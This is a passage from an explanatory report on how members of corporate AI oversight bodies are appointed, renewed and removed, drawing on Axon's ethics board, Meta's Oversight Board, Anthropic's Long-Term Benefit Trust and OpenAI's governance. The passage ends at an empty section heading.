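# How members of corporate AI oversight bodies are appointed and replaced

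## Who can put a person on an oversight body, and who can take them off?

An AI oversight body is a group of people who check a company's decisions from outside its management. Some only give advice, while others can overrule the company on certain questions or appoint and remove its directors. Companies have set them up since the late 2010s, usually reasoning that the law has not kept up with the technology and that a company that wants public trust has to arrange a check on itself. The company also writes the first rules for choosing the members, which is awkward because those members are supposed to check it.

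Four bodies illustrate most of the possibilities. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts who advised it on policing technology until most of them resigned in 2022. Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads stay up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC.

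### Advisers and directors

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board broadly, as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The definition covers groups with very different amounts of power. If the members are employees, senior management can disband the group at will. If they are outsiders with a contract, the contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions, but a company that refuses faces at most a claim for breach of contract. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and those powers are narrow. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law, but it may decline the Board's policy recommendations. Members of a purely advisory panel can do little more than go public or resign.

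A board of directors sits at the top of a corporation, where it chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explainer Anthropic published in 2023, lists the ways in which ordinary corporate law ties directors to stockholders: stockholders elect them, can remove them and can sue them, and companies often pay them in shares. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that back a start-up typically insist on board seats to limit their risk. In an ordinary company, then, whoever holds the votes decides who joins and leaves the board. Those votes need not be proportional to economic ownership. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, a single share with no economic rights (the Class F share, which belongs to a company of the co-founders) carries 50.1% of the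 general stockholder vote.

### Three legal forms

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose founding documents name a public benefit to pursue alongside profit. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, created the form in 2013. The directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider the interests of workers or the public only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. The difference can matter when control of a company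 is sold. Directors of a conventional company must then seek the best price for its stockholders, which is known as the "Revlon" duty, but the ruling that Cooley describes frees a PBC's directors from it.

The balancing duty is weak, however. A director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The PBC form widens what directors may consider, but stockholders still elect and remove them. Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

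In an ordinary trust, a trustee looks after property for a beneficiary, who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of a beneficiary, and Delaware permits one for any declared purpose that is not impossible to achieve. Because there is no beneficiary to sue, the law provides for an "enforcer", a person with the right to hold the trustees to the purpose. Under the statute as amended in August 2025 by the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, the trust's terms can name the enforcer and give that person the exclusive right to sue. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint one. By default, a person whose only interest is that of the general public cannot ask the court to do so.

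Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. It holds one special share, the Class T share, whose votes allow the trustees to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drew up the arrangement as outside lawyers or advisers to the company, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These are the parties with a right to go to court over the trust's purpose. Meta's Oversight Board also rests on a purpose trust, which passes Meta's money to a limited liability company (LLC) that pays the members.

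The last form is the nonprofit corporation without voting members. A nonprofit has directors but no stockholders. In some nonprofits, such as clubs and cooperatives, a membership elects the board. Many charities and hospitals have no such membership, so the directors elect each other and fill any empty seats themselves. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit of this type, and Morley and colleagues compare Anthropic's trustees to the directors of a hospital because they too appoint their successors. Public officials have some oversight of charities but no vote on who sits on their boards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example, spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025.

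### Five powers inside one word

"Appointment" sounds like a single act, but in the rules of a working body it covers at least five powers, which different people can hold. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) contain all of them:

- **Proposing a candidate.** A committee of sitting members looks for gaps in expertise and region, interviews people and draws up a slate. Anyone can suggest a name through a public portal, but the committee decides whom to put forward.
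- **Confirming a candidate.** The full Board votes on each name. Those with a majority go to the "individual managers" of the LLC, who appoint or reject them within 30 days.
- **Removing a member.** The only ground is a breach of the code of conduct, and members cannot lose their seats over their decisions about content. Two-thirds of the Board can ask for a removal. The managers can also start one themselves, with the consent of the individual trustees.
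- **Filling a vacancy.** The committee reviews upcoming vacancies as they arise. If the Board no longer has a member from each of seven world regions, it has at most six months to put that right.
- **Changing the rules on all of the above.** Two-thirds of the members can rewrite the article on membership if the managers consent. The managers can rewrite the article on their own role, but they need the consent of Meta and of the trust company that serves as corporate trustee.

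Meta has an indirect link to these decisions that the membership rules don't make apparent, because it selects the trustees and every individual trustee automatically serves as an individual manager. The individual trustees who consent to a removal are therefore also managers, and the power to confirm members traces back to Meta through its choice of trustees. This does not prove that Meta controls anyone, and the bylaws bar trustees and managers from interfering in rulings on content.

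A vacancy can decide who has a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the company's board in early October 2026, before the listing. The Trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. Its appointees therefore made up three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie. The Trust had lost its majority through a slow search, without anyone overruling it. The power to fill a vacancy can also be separate from the general power to choose members. Meta took part in choosing the Oversight Board's members in its early years, but the Board noted, when Meta was about to withdraw, that it was already by itself choosing replacements for members who resigned.

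The power to remove directors can also be shared more widely than the power to appoint them. *Our structure*, published by OpenAI, says the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, adds that the nonprofit board has the sole right to hire those directors but only a non-exclusive right to fire them. If a second party can also dismiss directors, they have reason to keep that party satisfied as well as the nonprofit board.

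The fifth power, amending the charter, is the easiest to overlook because it usually appears at the end of the document. An invented company, Larch, sets up a safety council of seven outsiders and gives up any right to propose members. The council finds its own candidates, confirms them by majority vote, fills its own vacancies and can expel a member only by a vote of five. The final clause of the charter lets Larch's directors amend it on 30 days' notice. Two years later, the council publishes a harsh report on a product. The directors amend the charter to expand the council to fifteen seats and let the chief executive fill the eight new ones. The seven original members keep their seats, but the eight new members can outvote them whenever they vote together. Larch may never need to do this, because council members who have read the final clause may soften their report.

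Real charters tend to be harder to change than Larch's. Under Meta's *LLC Agreement* (2019), amending the Oversight Board's charter, which ranks above its bylaws, requires the approval of a majority of the individual trustees, a majority of the Board's members, and Meta as the trust's founder, or settlor. Meta can therefore block a change but cannot force one through. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 design included what the company called "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the later share filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust.

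People without written powers to appoint or remove directors can also influence who sits on a board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and they named two people they wanted as new directors. The employees had no formal vote on the dismissal or the board's membership, but within days Altman was back and one of their two choices, Bret Taylor, chaired a new board.

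### Four routes to a seat

Four routes lead to a seat, depending on who makes the effective choice.

On a company-chosen panel, the company's managers pick the members and can remove them. On a self-perpetuating body, the sitting members choose their successors, as the directors of a nonprofit without voting members do. A trust-appointed director is a company director elected by the trustees of a separate trust rather than by the ordinary stockholders. An externally nominated member gets the seat through a party outside both the company and the body, which could be a university or a government. "Nominated" here can mean anything from a right to suggest names, which anyone has through the Oversight Board's portal, to a right to appoint a person whom the company cannot refuse.

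Most bodies change how they appoint members after they open, because a new body has no sitting members to choose the first ones. Schuett and colleagues separate the first members from later ones for this reason, and they consider the first choice particularly important because a bad one can make the whole body fail. Axon's board of directors appointed its first ethics advisers. Meta and the co-chairs jointly recruited the Oversight Board's first members. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and since then the existing trustees have selected new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

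One appointment route can also depend on another. The trustees of a trust elect Anthropic's Class T directors and choose their own successors, but the company chose the first trustees. Anyone who wants to know who controls a seat has to trace who appointed the people who fill it, who appointed those people in turn, and who could change the rules they work under.

### Insularity and capture

Insularity and capture are two problems with the membership of an oversight body that people often confuse. An insular body draws its members and their replacements from one narrow circle of people who know each other and tend to agree. Capture happens when the body comes to serve the party it was set up to check.

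An oversight body can be insular without being captured by the company it oversees. Nine academics who trained in the same two departments might take no money from the company and choose their successors from among their former students. They may be very hard on the company, but they are also likely to miss the same things, and none of them is placed to notice. A panel made up of a police chief, a civil rights lawyer, an engineer and a bishop, each from a different country, is more diverse, but it is open to capture if the chief executive can dismiss any member by email.

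A rule against insularity may do nothing about capture, and vice versa. The Oversight Board must have members from seven regions, which works against insularity, but a company could meet that requirement by appointing loyal friends from each region. The board's ban on removing members over their rulings works against capture, as does the rule that Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company, but neither rule prevents a body whose members all know each other. Fan and Nguyen describe the start-ups that build the largest AI models as an insular world, in which the same venture funds and technology companies hold interwoven investments. People who understand the technology well enough to oversee it will often have worked in that world, so even a body that searches in good faith may end up with a narrow membership.

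Some remedies for capture may make insularity worse. Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members, because otherwise the company could influence its direction over time. But sitting members will find it easiest to judge, and to trust, people they already know.

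## What happens when the company picks its own advisers?

Axon's AI ethics board lasted four years, and for most of that time both the company and the board's members seem to have thought it was working. Its history is unusually easy to follow because the members published reports while they served, and nine of them published another after they quit.

### Axon's first eight

Axon (2018) announced the board on 26 April 2018, the day of its first meeting, and named eight members. Two ran police forces and a third was president of the Police Foundation, a research group. Barry Friedman, who later chaired the board, was a law professor and directed the Policing Project at New York University. The rest worked on computer science, privacy or AI policy. Their job was to advise Axon on AI products in development. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (Axon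 AI Ethics Board, 2019), Axon picked this first group with some consultation. It offered each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Some accepted the money, some gave it to charity and some declined it.

Forty-two civil rights and privacy organisations wrote to the new board on the same day. They warned that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central place to people from the most heavily policed communities. Harlan Yu, whose nonprofit Upturn signed the letter, complained in Route Fifty's *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* (2018) that nobody on the board directly represented the people most affected by Axon's technology.

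The members later conceded that the board was less diverse than it should be. In Axon's defence, they said the company had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice movements, but most had declined, partly because members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A company can invite its harshest critics in good faith and still end up with a milder panel, because the critics who most dislike its terms stay away. This is easy to miss when looking at a list of members.

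### How the members came to choose their colleagues

Axon added three members in March 2019, Police Magazine reported: Mecole Jordan, who ran a coalition of community and religious organisations; Christy Lopez, who taught law at Georgetown; and Kathleen O'Toole, a former Seattle police chief. Axon announced the appointments, but the initial members had suggested the names and the existing board had ratified them. Axon had picked the initial members itself, but within a year the board had begun to select new ones.

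Some members of Axon's AI Ethics Board raised concerns about the board perpetuating itself. The board responded by discussing a more orderly way to nominate people and promising clearer rules. The computer scientist Wael Abd-Almageed, the privacy scholar Danielle Citron and the criminal justice campaigner Chris Harris joined in March 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. Their appointment brought more women and people from minorities onto the board.

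The members had a say in appointments because Axon went along with it, not because they had a written right to one. The board's operating principles were six commitments from Axon about what the company would tell the board or discuss with it. They didn't cover who could appoint or dismiss members, or how long members served.

The Policing Project gave the board some distance from the company in another way. Members had worried that their meetings were not achieving enough, so Axon asked the Policing Project to act as the board's staff, and no member objected. Its lawyers drafted the agendas, ran the discussions and helped to write the reports. Axon paid it $20,000 towards this work and the first report. The arrangement left Axon with little control over the agenda, but it also gave a large role to one small organisation, whose director held a seat on the board. By January 2023 Jordan, who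 now used the surname McBride, was the Policing Project's advocacy director.

### Was the board captured from the start?

A panel like this is arguably captured before it meets, because the company picks the members, pays them, binds them to secrecy and can ignore their recommendations. Nobody involved disputed the last point. Friedman told Route Fifty in 2018 that he would have been surprised if Axon had given the board any power to block a product.

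The main evidence on the other side is the case of face recognition. Software that matches faces against a police database would have been an obvious addition to Axon's body cameras, and police agencies wanted it. The board set up a face recognition subcommittee, considered hypothetical uses such as finding missing people, and concluded in June 2019 that the technology was too unreliable to justify ethically. It made more errors with women than with men, and with people of colour than with white people. The board asked Axon to promise not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, as Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported.

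This probably required Axon to give up less than it seems. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* shows that Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, had already called the technology too inaccurate for police work in August 2018. So Axon already agreed with the board to some extent. But it was still researching whether and how to introduce face matching, and going back on a public promise would be harder than setting aside private doubts.

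The board also influenced Axon on issues other than face recognition. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support legislation on licence plate readers. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that Axon accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations when it developed an in-car camera that could read licence plates.

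The members didn't behave as if Axon had captured them, either. Axon at first said it could not dictate how police forces used its products, and the board kept arguing against this and described the disagreement in a public report. On this evidence the strong version of the claim is wrong, but the evidence is consistent with a weaker one. The board could change Axon's position on questions where management was undecided or only mildly committed, but until 2022 its influence had not been publicly tested against a chief executive who had made up his mind.

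### The drone vote and the announcement

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. According to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), the board spent more than a year on the idea. It considered only the use its members thought most defensible, in which police would fly the drone into a situation where an officer might otherwise have to shoot someone.

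The board first designed a trial with every safeguard it wanted. A human would make each decision to fire, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon, and a police force would need permission from its local legislature. In May 2022 the members voted eight to four to advise Axon against running even this version. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a small trial, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police forces would follow the safeguards.

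Before the board could explain its reasoning to Axon, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later, on 31 May, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The board had never evaluated that use. Friedman called an emergency meeting that night, and the members had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). They pleaded with Axon to wait.

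Smith announced the plan on Thursday 2 June, in a press release that mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words in. The board issued a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", and Axon posted it on Twitter later that day. The next day, Smith denied that he had ignored his advisers. In an interview in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he argued that the public disagreement proved "our board is not a whitewash". Nine members resigned on Monday 6 June, and Axon announced the same day that it was pausing the project.

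Whether Axon broke its first operating principle depends on which part one reads. The company had promised to discuss new products with the board "before launching" them, and Smith could fairly reply that he had launched nothing. But under the same principle, the company had also promised the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any risky technology that Axon was *considering*. Axon gave the board two days' notice of a decision it had already made, which is hard to reconcile with the second promise, and the former members called it a breach.

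The board very likely had 12 members, though accounts differ. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release from the day of the resignations, gives 13. The longer report that the former members wrote six months later gives 12, which matches a vote of eight to four.

Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it. That person can hardly have resigned over the drone alone, and the way Axon had treated the board must have mattered a good deal. Only two of the nine, Friedman and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, came from the group that Axon originally picked. The other seven had joined after the members began suggesting names. This fits the idea that members suggested by colleagues are more willing to defy the company, but the evidence is weak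 because several of the original eight members may already have left the board.

### A new council with an Axon executive in charge

Axon did not refill the nine seats, and the old board disbanded shortly after the resignations. In September 2022 the company launched an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and in October it added a British branch (Axon, 2022). An Axon vice president leads the council, though The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) gives the rank as executive vice president. In a shareholder proposal, a foundation complained that the council had replaced both the ethics board and a coalition of community leaders that the board had persuaded Axon to set up. It added that Smith had still not committed to following the council's advice.

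It is unclear how people gain or lose a seat on this council. In September 2023, The Markup found no operating principles for the council on Axon's website and no public reports, and Axon would not make members available for interviews. The old board's reports had also disappeared from the site. Axon has since posted the council's 2023 year-end report. Axon's page *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as an independent body of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain, who review a limited number of early-stage products each year.

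The new council may well be less insular than the old board. The 42 organisations complained in 2018 that nobody spoke for heavily policed communities, and a council of community leaders and restorative justice advocates seems to answer that complaint better. But the council is more exposed to capture because a company executive is in charge, while the old board had an outside chair and a university centre that wrote its agendas.

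The latest public sign of the council's work concerns face-matching body cameras, which Axon began testing with the police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025, against watch lists of about 7,000 people. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that the company was proceeding "with insights from" the council, but he did not describe the insights or say whether any member had disagreed. He described the 2019 pause as Axon's own decision, without mentioning the old ethics board.

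The old board's conditions for going further were that the technology should work equally well for every group and that no jurisdiction should adopt it without an open and democratic process. Axon acknowledged in the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy disproportionately for darker-skinned people. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's privacy assessment on the day of the public announcement. Friedman objected that Axon had simply found an agency willing to go ahead. Smith answered that the trial is early research, that accuracy has improved a great deal since 2019 and that a human reviews every match. The trial was still running in April 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

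Axon's restraint on body cameras outlasted the board that had recommended it by more than three years, and a purely cosmetic promise would probably not have lasted that long. But when Axon decided to revisit the question, the people who had set the conditions no longer had a formal role in judging whether the company had met them.

### Why the members resigned, and what it cost them

Jeremy Gillula, one of the board's original eight members, told MuckRock in 2019 that the board could not force Axon to do anything and that its power lay in its ability to speak. Non-disclosure agreements limited that ability. Members could talk freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but they had to keep quiet about products still in development, and permanently about any that Axon dropped. A member who objected to an unannounced product could argue privately or ask Axon for permission to speak.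 The only public action a member could take without permission, and without revealing secrets, was to resign.

Axon also acted quickly, pausing the project within four days of announcing it, but the effect of the resignations was harder to sustain. Friedman and colleagues noted in January 2023 that Smith was again trying to win teachers, policymakers and the public over to armed drones. That April the company wrote of a long-term interest in robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for military and police use. By then Axon had still not shipped a Taser drone to any customer, but it described the idea as being at an early stage, so the resignations may have delayed little.

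Mass resignation can put much more pressure on a company that depends on the people leaving. OpenAI could not have carried on without the employees who threatened to leave in November 2023, whereas Axon could build and sell all its products without an ethics board. The nine board members who resigned could withdraw only their reputations, and Axon could look for other people with good reputations.

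The members who resigned gave up several things, including access to information and a say over who came next. Their resignation statement said they had had an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were thinking of building. No serving or former police chief signed the statement, while Protocol counted two former chiefs on the board, so both must have been among the three members who stayed. Smith said that the former chiefs had supported the drone proposal. If Axon had kept the board going under its old practice, in which sitting members approved new ones, two of the three people voting on the replacements would have been former police chiefs. Axon instead started again and had a new body in place three months later.

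This loss can be overstated. The members' role in appointments was a custom, so staying would have preserved their influence only as long as Axon chose to respect it. A company prepared to skip a promised consultation on drones could also have skipped one on new members. Still, a threat to resign works best before anyone carries it out, and the nine could use theirs only once. If the operating principles had given remaining or departing members a right to approve their successors, the nine would have lost less influence by leaving and put more pressure on Axon.

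### Google's council of 2019

In late March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, whom it had chosen itself, to advise on difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to remove one member, Kay Coles James, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. There were also objections to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; staff had protested the year before about Google's work on military drone footage. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, little more than a week after the announcement, Google dissolved the council before it had met.

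Google's critics objected to members it had appointed, whereas Axon's had complained that some people were left out. Google had presumably wanted some political breadth, a sensible precaution against insularity, but many of its employees would not accept it. Because Google alone had picked the members, every objection to a member became an objection to the company. No nominating committee or outside appointer shared responsibility for the choices, and there were no sitting members to defend a colleague they had worked with. Axon's board survived an open letter from 42 organisations on its first day, perhaps because its critics wanted to influence the board and did not ask Axon to abolish it.

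### OpenAI's commission and expert council

OpenAI has used panels with narrower tasks. In April 2025 it named the members of a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy. The members, whose standing did not depend on OpenAI, included the labour leader Dolores Huerta; Monica Lozano, who ran a college foundation and sat on Apple's board; and Robert Ross, a former head of a large Californian health foundation.

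OpenAI wanted to free its business from its nonprofit's control, which required the approval of California's attorney general. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, noted that OpenAI picked the advisers only a week after a group of nonprofits and labour organisations had petitioned him to stop the plan. A commission of respected Californians could help to show that the nonprofit still had a future. Goldman's inference about motive is plausible, although the commission could have helped both OpenAI's public image and its charitable work.

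The commission also shows that a company can limit a panel's influence without choosing pliable members. Its job was to advise on how the nonprofit should help communities. It was not asked whether the nonprofit should give up control of the business, which was the petitioners' concern. Even an independent member could have given good advice on grants without addressing the decision in dispute.

In October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members mostly study mental health or the effects of technology on young people. OpenAI chose the members and said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. Like Axon's board, the council can advise the company but cannot overrule it.

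### The companies' case

Companies have reasonable arguments for choosing their own advisers, and the experience of Axon's board supports some of them. Useful advice has to come early, while a design is still easy to change, so the company must show outsiders products that competitors don't know about. The board's members reported in 2019 that Axon had answered every request for information and that the non-disclosure agreements had made its engineers more willing to talk. A company may be less open with advisers it didn't help choose.

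No law required Axon to consult anyone, and Friedman said in 2018 that other vendors were rushing ahead with face recognition and "aren't having these conversations". For a company in Axon's position, the realistic alternative to a panel it picks itself may be no panel. Several of the people involved saw this as an argument for legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

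During the drone dispute, Smith defended the board's lack of governing rights in an online question session reported by Protocol. He wrote that Axon makes tools for police, and that the board's purpose was to bring in people who were sceptical of the police. If the board had governing rights over the company, he said, Axon would have to balance it with members more favourable to law enforcement, which would defeat that purpose. On this view, a company can invite its critics to advise it because they have no power to overrule it.

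There is probably some truth in this. Axon did seat people willing to embarrass it, and a company choosing directors with real votes would likely have been more careful. But the argument only justifies withholding a veto. It doesn't justify skipping the consultation Axon had promised, or letting the company choose the sceptics itself when a university, say, could do it. By 2019 Axon's own board was already finding and approving new members, and the company had welcomed the help.

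## How did Meta's Oversight Board come to choose its own members?

Meta's Oversight Board also started with members the company had helped pick and later came to choose its own. This happened by custom at Axon, whereas Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced the change before the Board had any members.

The Board judges posts, and this work involves AI because software makes many of Meta's first decisions about what to take down, and AI tools now produce some of the posts in dispute. The Board also seems to want a larger part in overseeing AI. In October 2026 it wrote an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). A few months earlier, according to Quartz (2026), the Board and Meta had been discussing how the Board's model could evolve to cover AI governance.

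### How Facebook found the first twenty

Facebook published its selection plan in September 2019. *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process*, by the company's director of governance, Brent Harris, described six steps. Facebook first gathered names from people who had taken part in its public consultation about the Board, and hired consultants and executive search firms to find more. The law firm Jenner & Block then screened candidates for conflicts of interest. The screening excluded current and former Facebook employees, employees' spouses, significant shareholders, serving government officials, government lobbyists and senior party officials. Another search firm, Heidrick & Struggles, helped with the interviews, and Facebook reviewed the candidates for diversity of region, politics, religion and profession.

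In the fifth step, Facebook would offer a few people the post of co-chair, and those who accepted would work with the company to select and interview the other members. The trustees would formally appoint all the members, including the co-chairs. The last step was training in Facebook's rules and how it enforced them.

There was also a public call for candidates, and the law firm Baker McKenzie helped set up a website where people could recommend themselves or someone else for the Board. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, published in December, Harris reported strong interest from around the world. Facebook had hoped to name the members by the end of 2019, but delayed to consider names that were still coming in. Harris did not say how many people the public suggested or how many of them were interviewed, so the call may have contributed a lot to the first group or almost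 nothing.

On 6 May 2020 Facebook announced 20 members, among them a Yemeni Nobel laureate and human rights activists from Pakistan and West Africa, according to The World's *Facebook announces first members of new oversight board on content moderation*. NDTV listed the four co-chairs: Catalina Botero-Marino, dean of a Colombian law school and formerly the Organization of American States' expert on freedom of expression; Jamal Greene, who taught constitutional law in the United States; Michael McConnell, a former federal judge who also taught constitutional law there; and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Facebook could not remove any of the 20 members.

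The co-chairs' involvement gave Facebook less control over the other 16 seats than Axon had over its first eight. It is hard to tell how much less, because the plan didn't specify what would happen if the co-chairs and the company disagreed about a candidate. The trustees did little to limit Facebook's control at this stage. Facebook was still looking for trustees in December 2019, with the help of another search firm, and until it found some, the only trustee was the trust company it had hired.

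Facebook's criteria probably mattered as much as its votes. It wanted people with "a commitment to the board as an institution" and experience of deliberating collegially, and it welcomed "constructive critics" of the company. These are sensible qualities in a colleague, but the first would have excluded anyone who thought Facebook should not fund its own court of appeal, much as a non-disclosure agreement kept Axon's harshest critics away.

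### Meta's withdrawal

Meta and the Board continued to choose members together for a while. In May 2022 Meta announced the appointment of Paolo Carozza, Khaled Mansour and Pamela San Martin. Harris (2022) wrote in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* that Meta had selected them "together with the board". The Board then had 23 members. Kenji Yoshino joined in February 2023.

Under the bylaws, Meta's role in choosing members ended when the founding members finished their first terms. In spring 2023 the Oversight Board announced that 17 of the members appointed in 2020 had started second terms on 1 April. Meta had no part in renewing them, and it would leave the selection process once two appointments already under way were complete. Greene, a co-chair, had left in January, and the remaining co-chairs had replaced him with Evelyn Aswad, another founding member, with the members'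 support and without Meta's involvement.

The Board changed its planned size at the same time. Facebook had intended to recruit 40 people, but after three years of operation the Board concluded that 26 was the best number. It informed Meta of the decision without asking first, which suggests that the company did not control it.

Having 26 members rather than 40 also meant that members chosen without Meta would join mostly when others left. Meta had taken part in choosing at least 22 members: the 17 who were renewed, the three from 2022 and the two still to come. They would have been a slim majority on a board of 40, leaving up to 18 seats for the Board to fill without Meta. With 26 members, it had at most four such seats, plus any that fell vacant. The Board said that 26 people could deliberate in a more timely and regular way, which is believable, and it hears ordinary cases in panels of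 five. Nothing suggests that the members chose 26 to protect their own influence.

Some of the founding members have since left. Maina Kiai stepped down in 2023, and a later notice from the Oversight Board thanked Aswad on her departure after three years as co-chair. Thorning-Schmidt and McConnell have reached the six-year limit for co-chairs, but this does not by itself end their membership. Ordinary members can serve up to three three-year terms, so anyone remaining from 2020 should now be in a final term that ends in 2029, and the three members who joined in May 2022 can stay until 2031.

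### How the Board picks members now

A candidate needs approval from the membership committee, the full Board and the trustees, who act for this purpose as managers of the LLC, the company that employs the Board's staff. Under the Oversight Board's June 2025 bylaws, a co-chair leads the committee, which has at least three members who normally serve for a year. The committee can hire search firms, as Facebook did. People can also apply directly, and the Oversight Board's *Board Member Candidate Privacy Notice* (2024) says that both the trustees and the Board's own companies will handle their details.

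Less than half of the Board can provide the required "majority of the board", because a quorum is more than half of the members and a candidate needs the support of more than half of those present. If the Board had 26 members, 14 could hold a meeting and eight could approve a candidate. The managers then appoint or reject the candidate. The bylaws direct them to maintain the balance between regions but do not limit their reasons for rejecting a candidate.

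Keeping a seat is much easier than getting one. Twice a year the committee lists the members who are due for renewal and want to stay, and the managers automatically approve everyone who has fulfilled the duties in their contract. Sitting members do not have to compete with new candidates. Automatic renewal protects members who have annoyed Meta or the trustees, but it also slows turnover.

Members can't lose their seats mid-term because of their rulings, but it is less clear whether the managers could deny them another term for that reason. The trust agreement, which outranks the bylaws, refers to the managers deciding not to keep a member for another term. The clause names no grounds for that decision. It requires the trustees to consent, but the trustees and the individual managers are the same people.

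A member who resigns must give 60 days' notice, and the committee looks for a replacement in the usual way. The bylaws set a deadline for filling the seat only when the Board has lost its last member from one of the seven regions.

Much of this procedure was already in the bylaws that the Oversight Board used in February 2023. The main changes concern the Board's size and its co-chairs:

| | February 2023 bylaws | June 2025 bylaws |
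|---|---|---|
| Size | "Ideal size" of 40 | No target |
| Who confirms new members | The trustees | The same people, as managers of the LLC |
| Who may recommend candidates | The public, Meta and Board members, through the website | The website remains, with no list of who may use it |
| Who chooses co-chairs | Outgoing co-chairs, after consulting the Board; the trustees confirm | Serving co-chairs and the Board; all the managers confirm |
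| Who can remove a co-chair from that post | Two-thirds of the Board, with the trustees' approval | Two-thirds of the Board, with the managers' approval, or the managers alone |
| Co-chairs' part in running the organisation | They attend trustees' meetings and may help to manage the staff | They are managers themselves and share decisions on the budget and the executive director |

These changes gave the co-chairs a formal share in decisions about money and senior staff, which the trustees used to dominate, but also let the managers remove a co-chair from that post without a vote of the Board. The managers can include six trustees and at most five co-chairs, and the co-chair facing removal would have to stand aside. If the managers decide by simple majority, the trustees could therefore remove a co-chair whom all the other co-chairs supported. That person would keep an ordinary seat on the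 Board. But co-chairs take turns leading the membership committee, so the trustees now have some influence over who runs the search for new members.

### Meta's hold over the trustees

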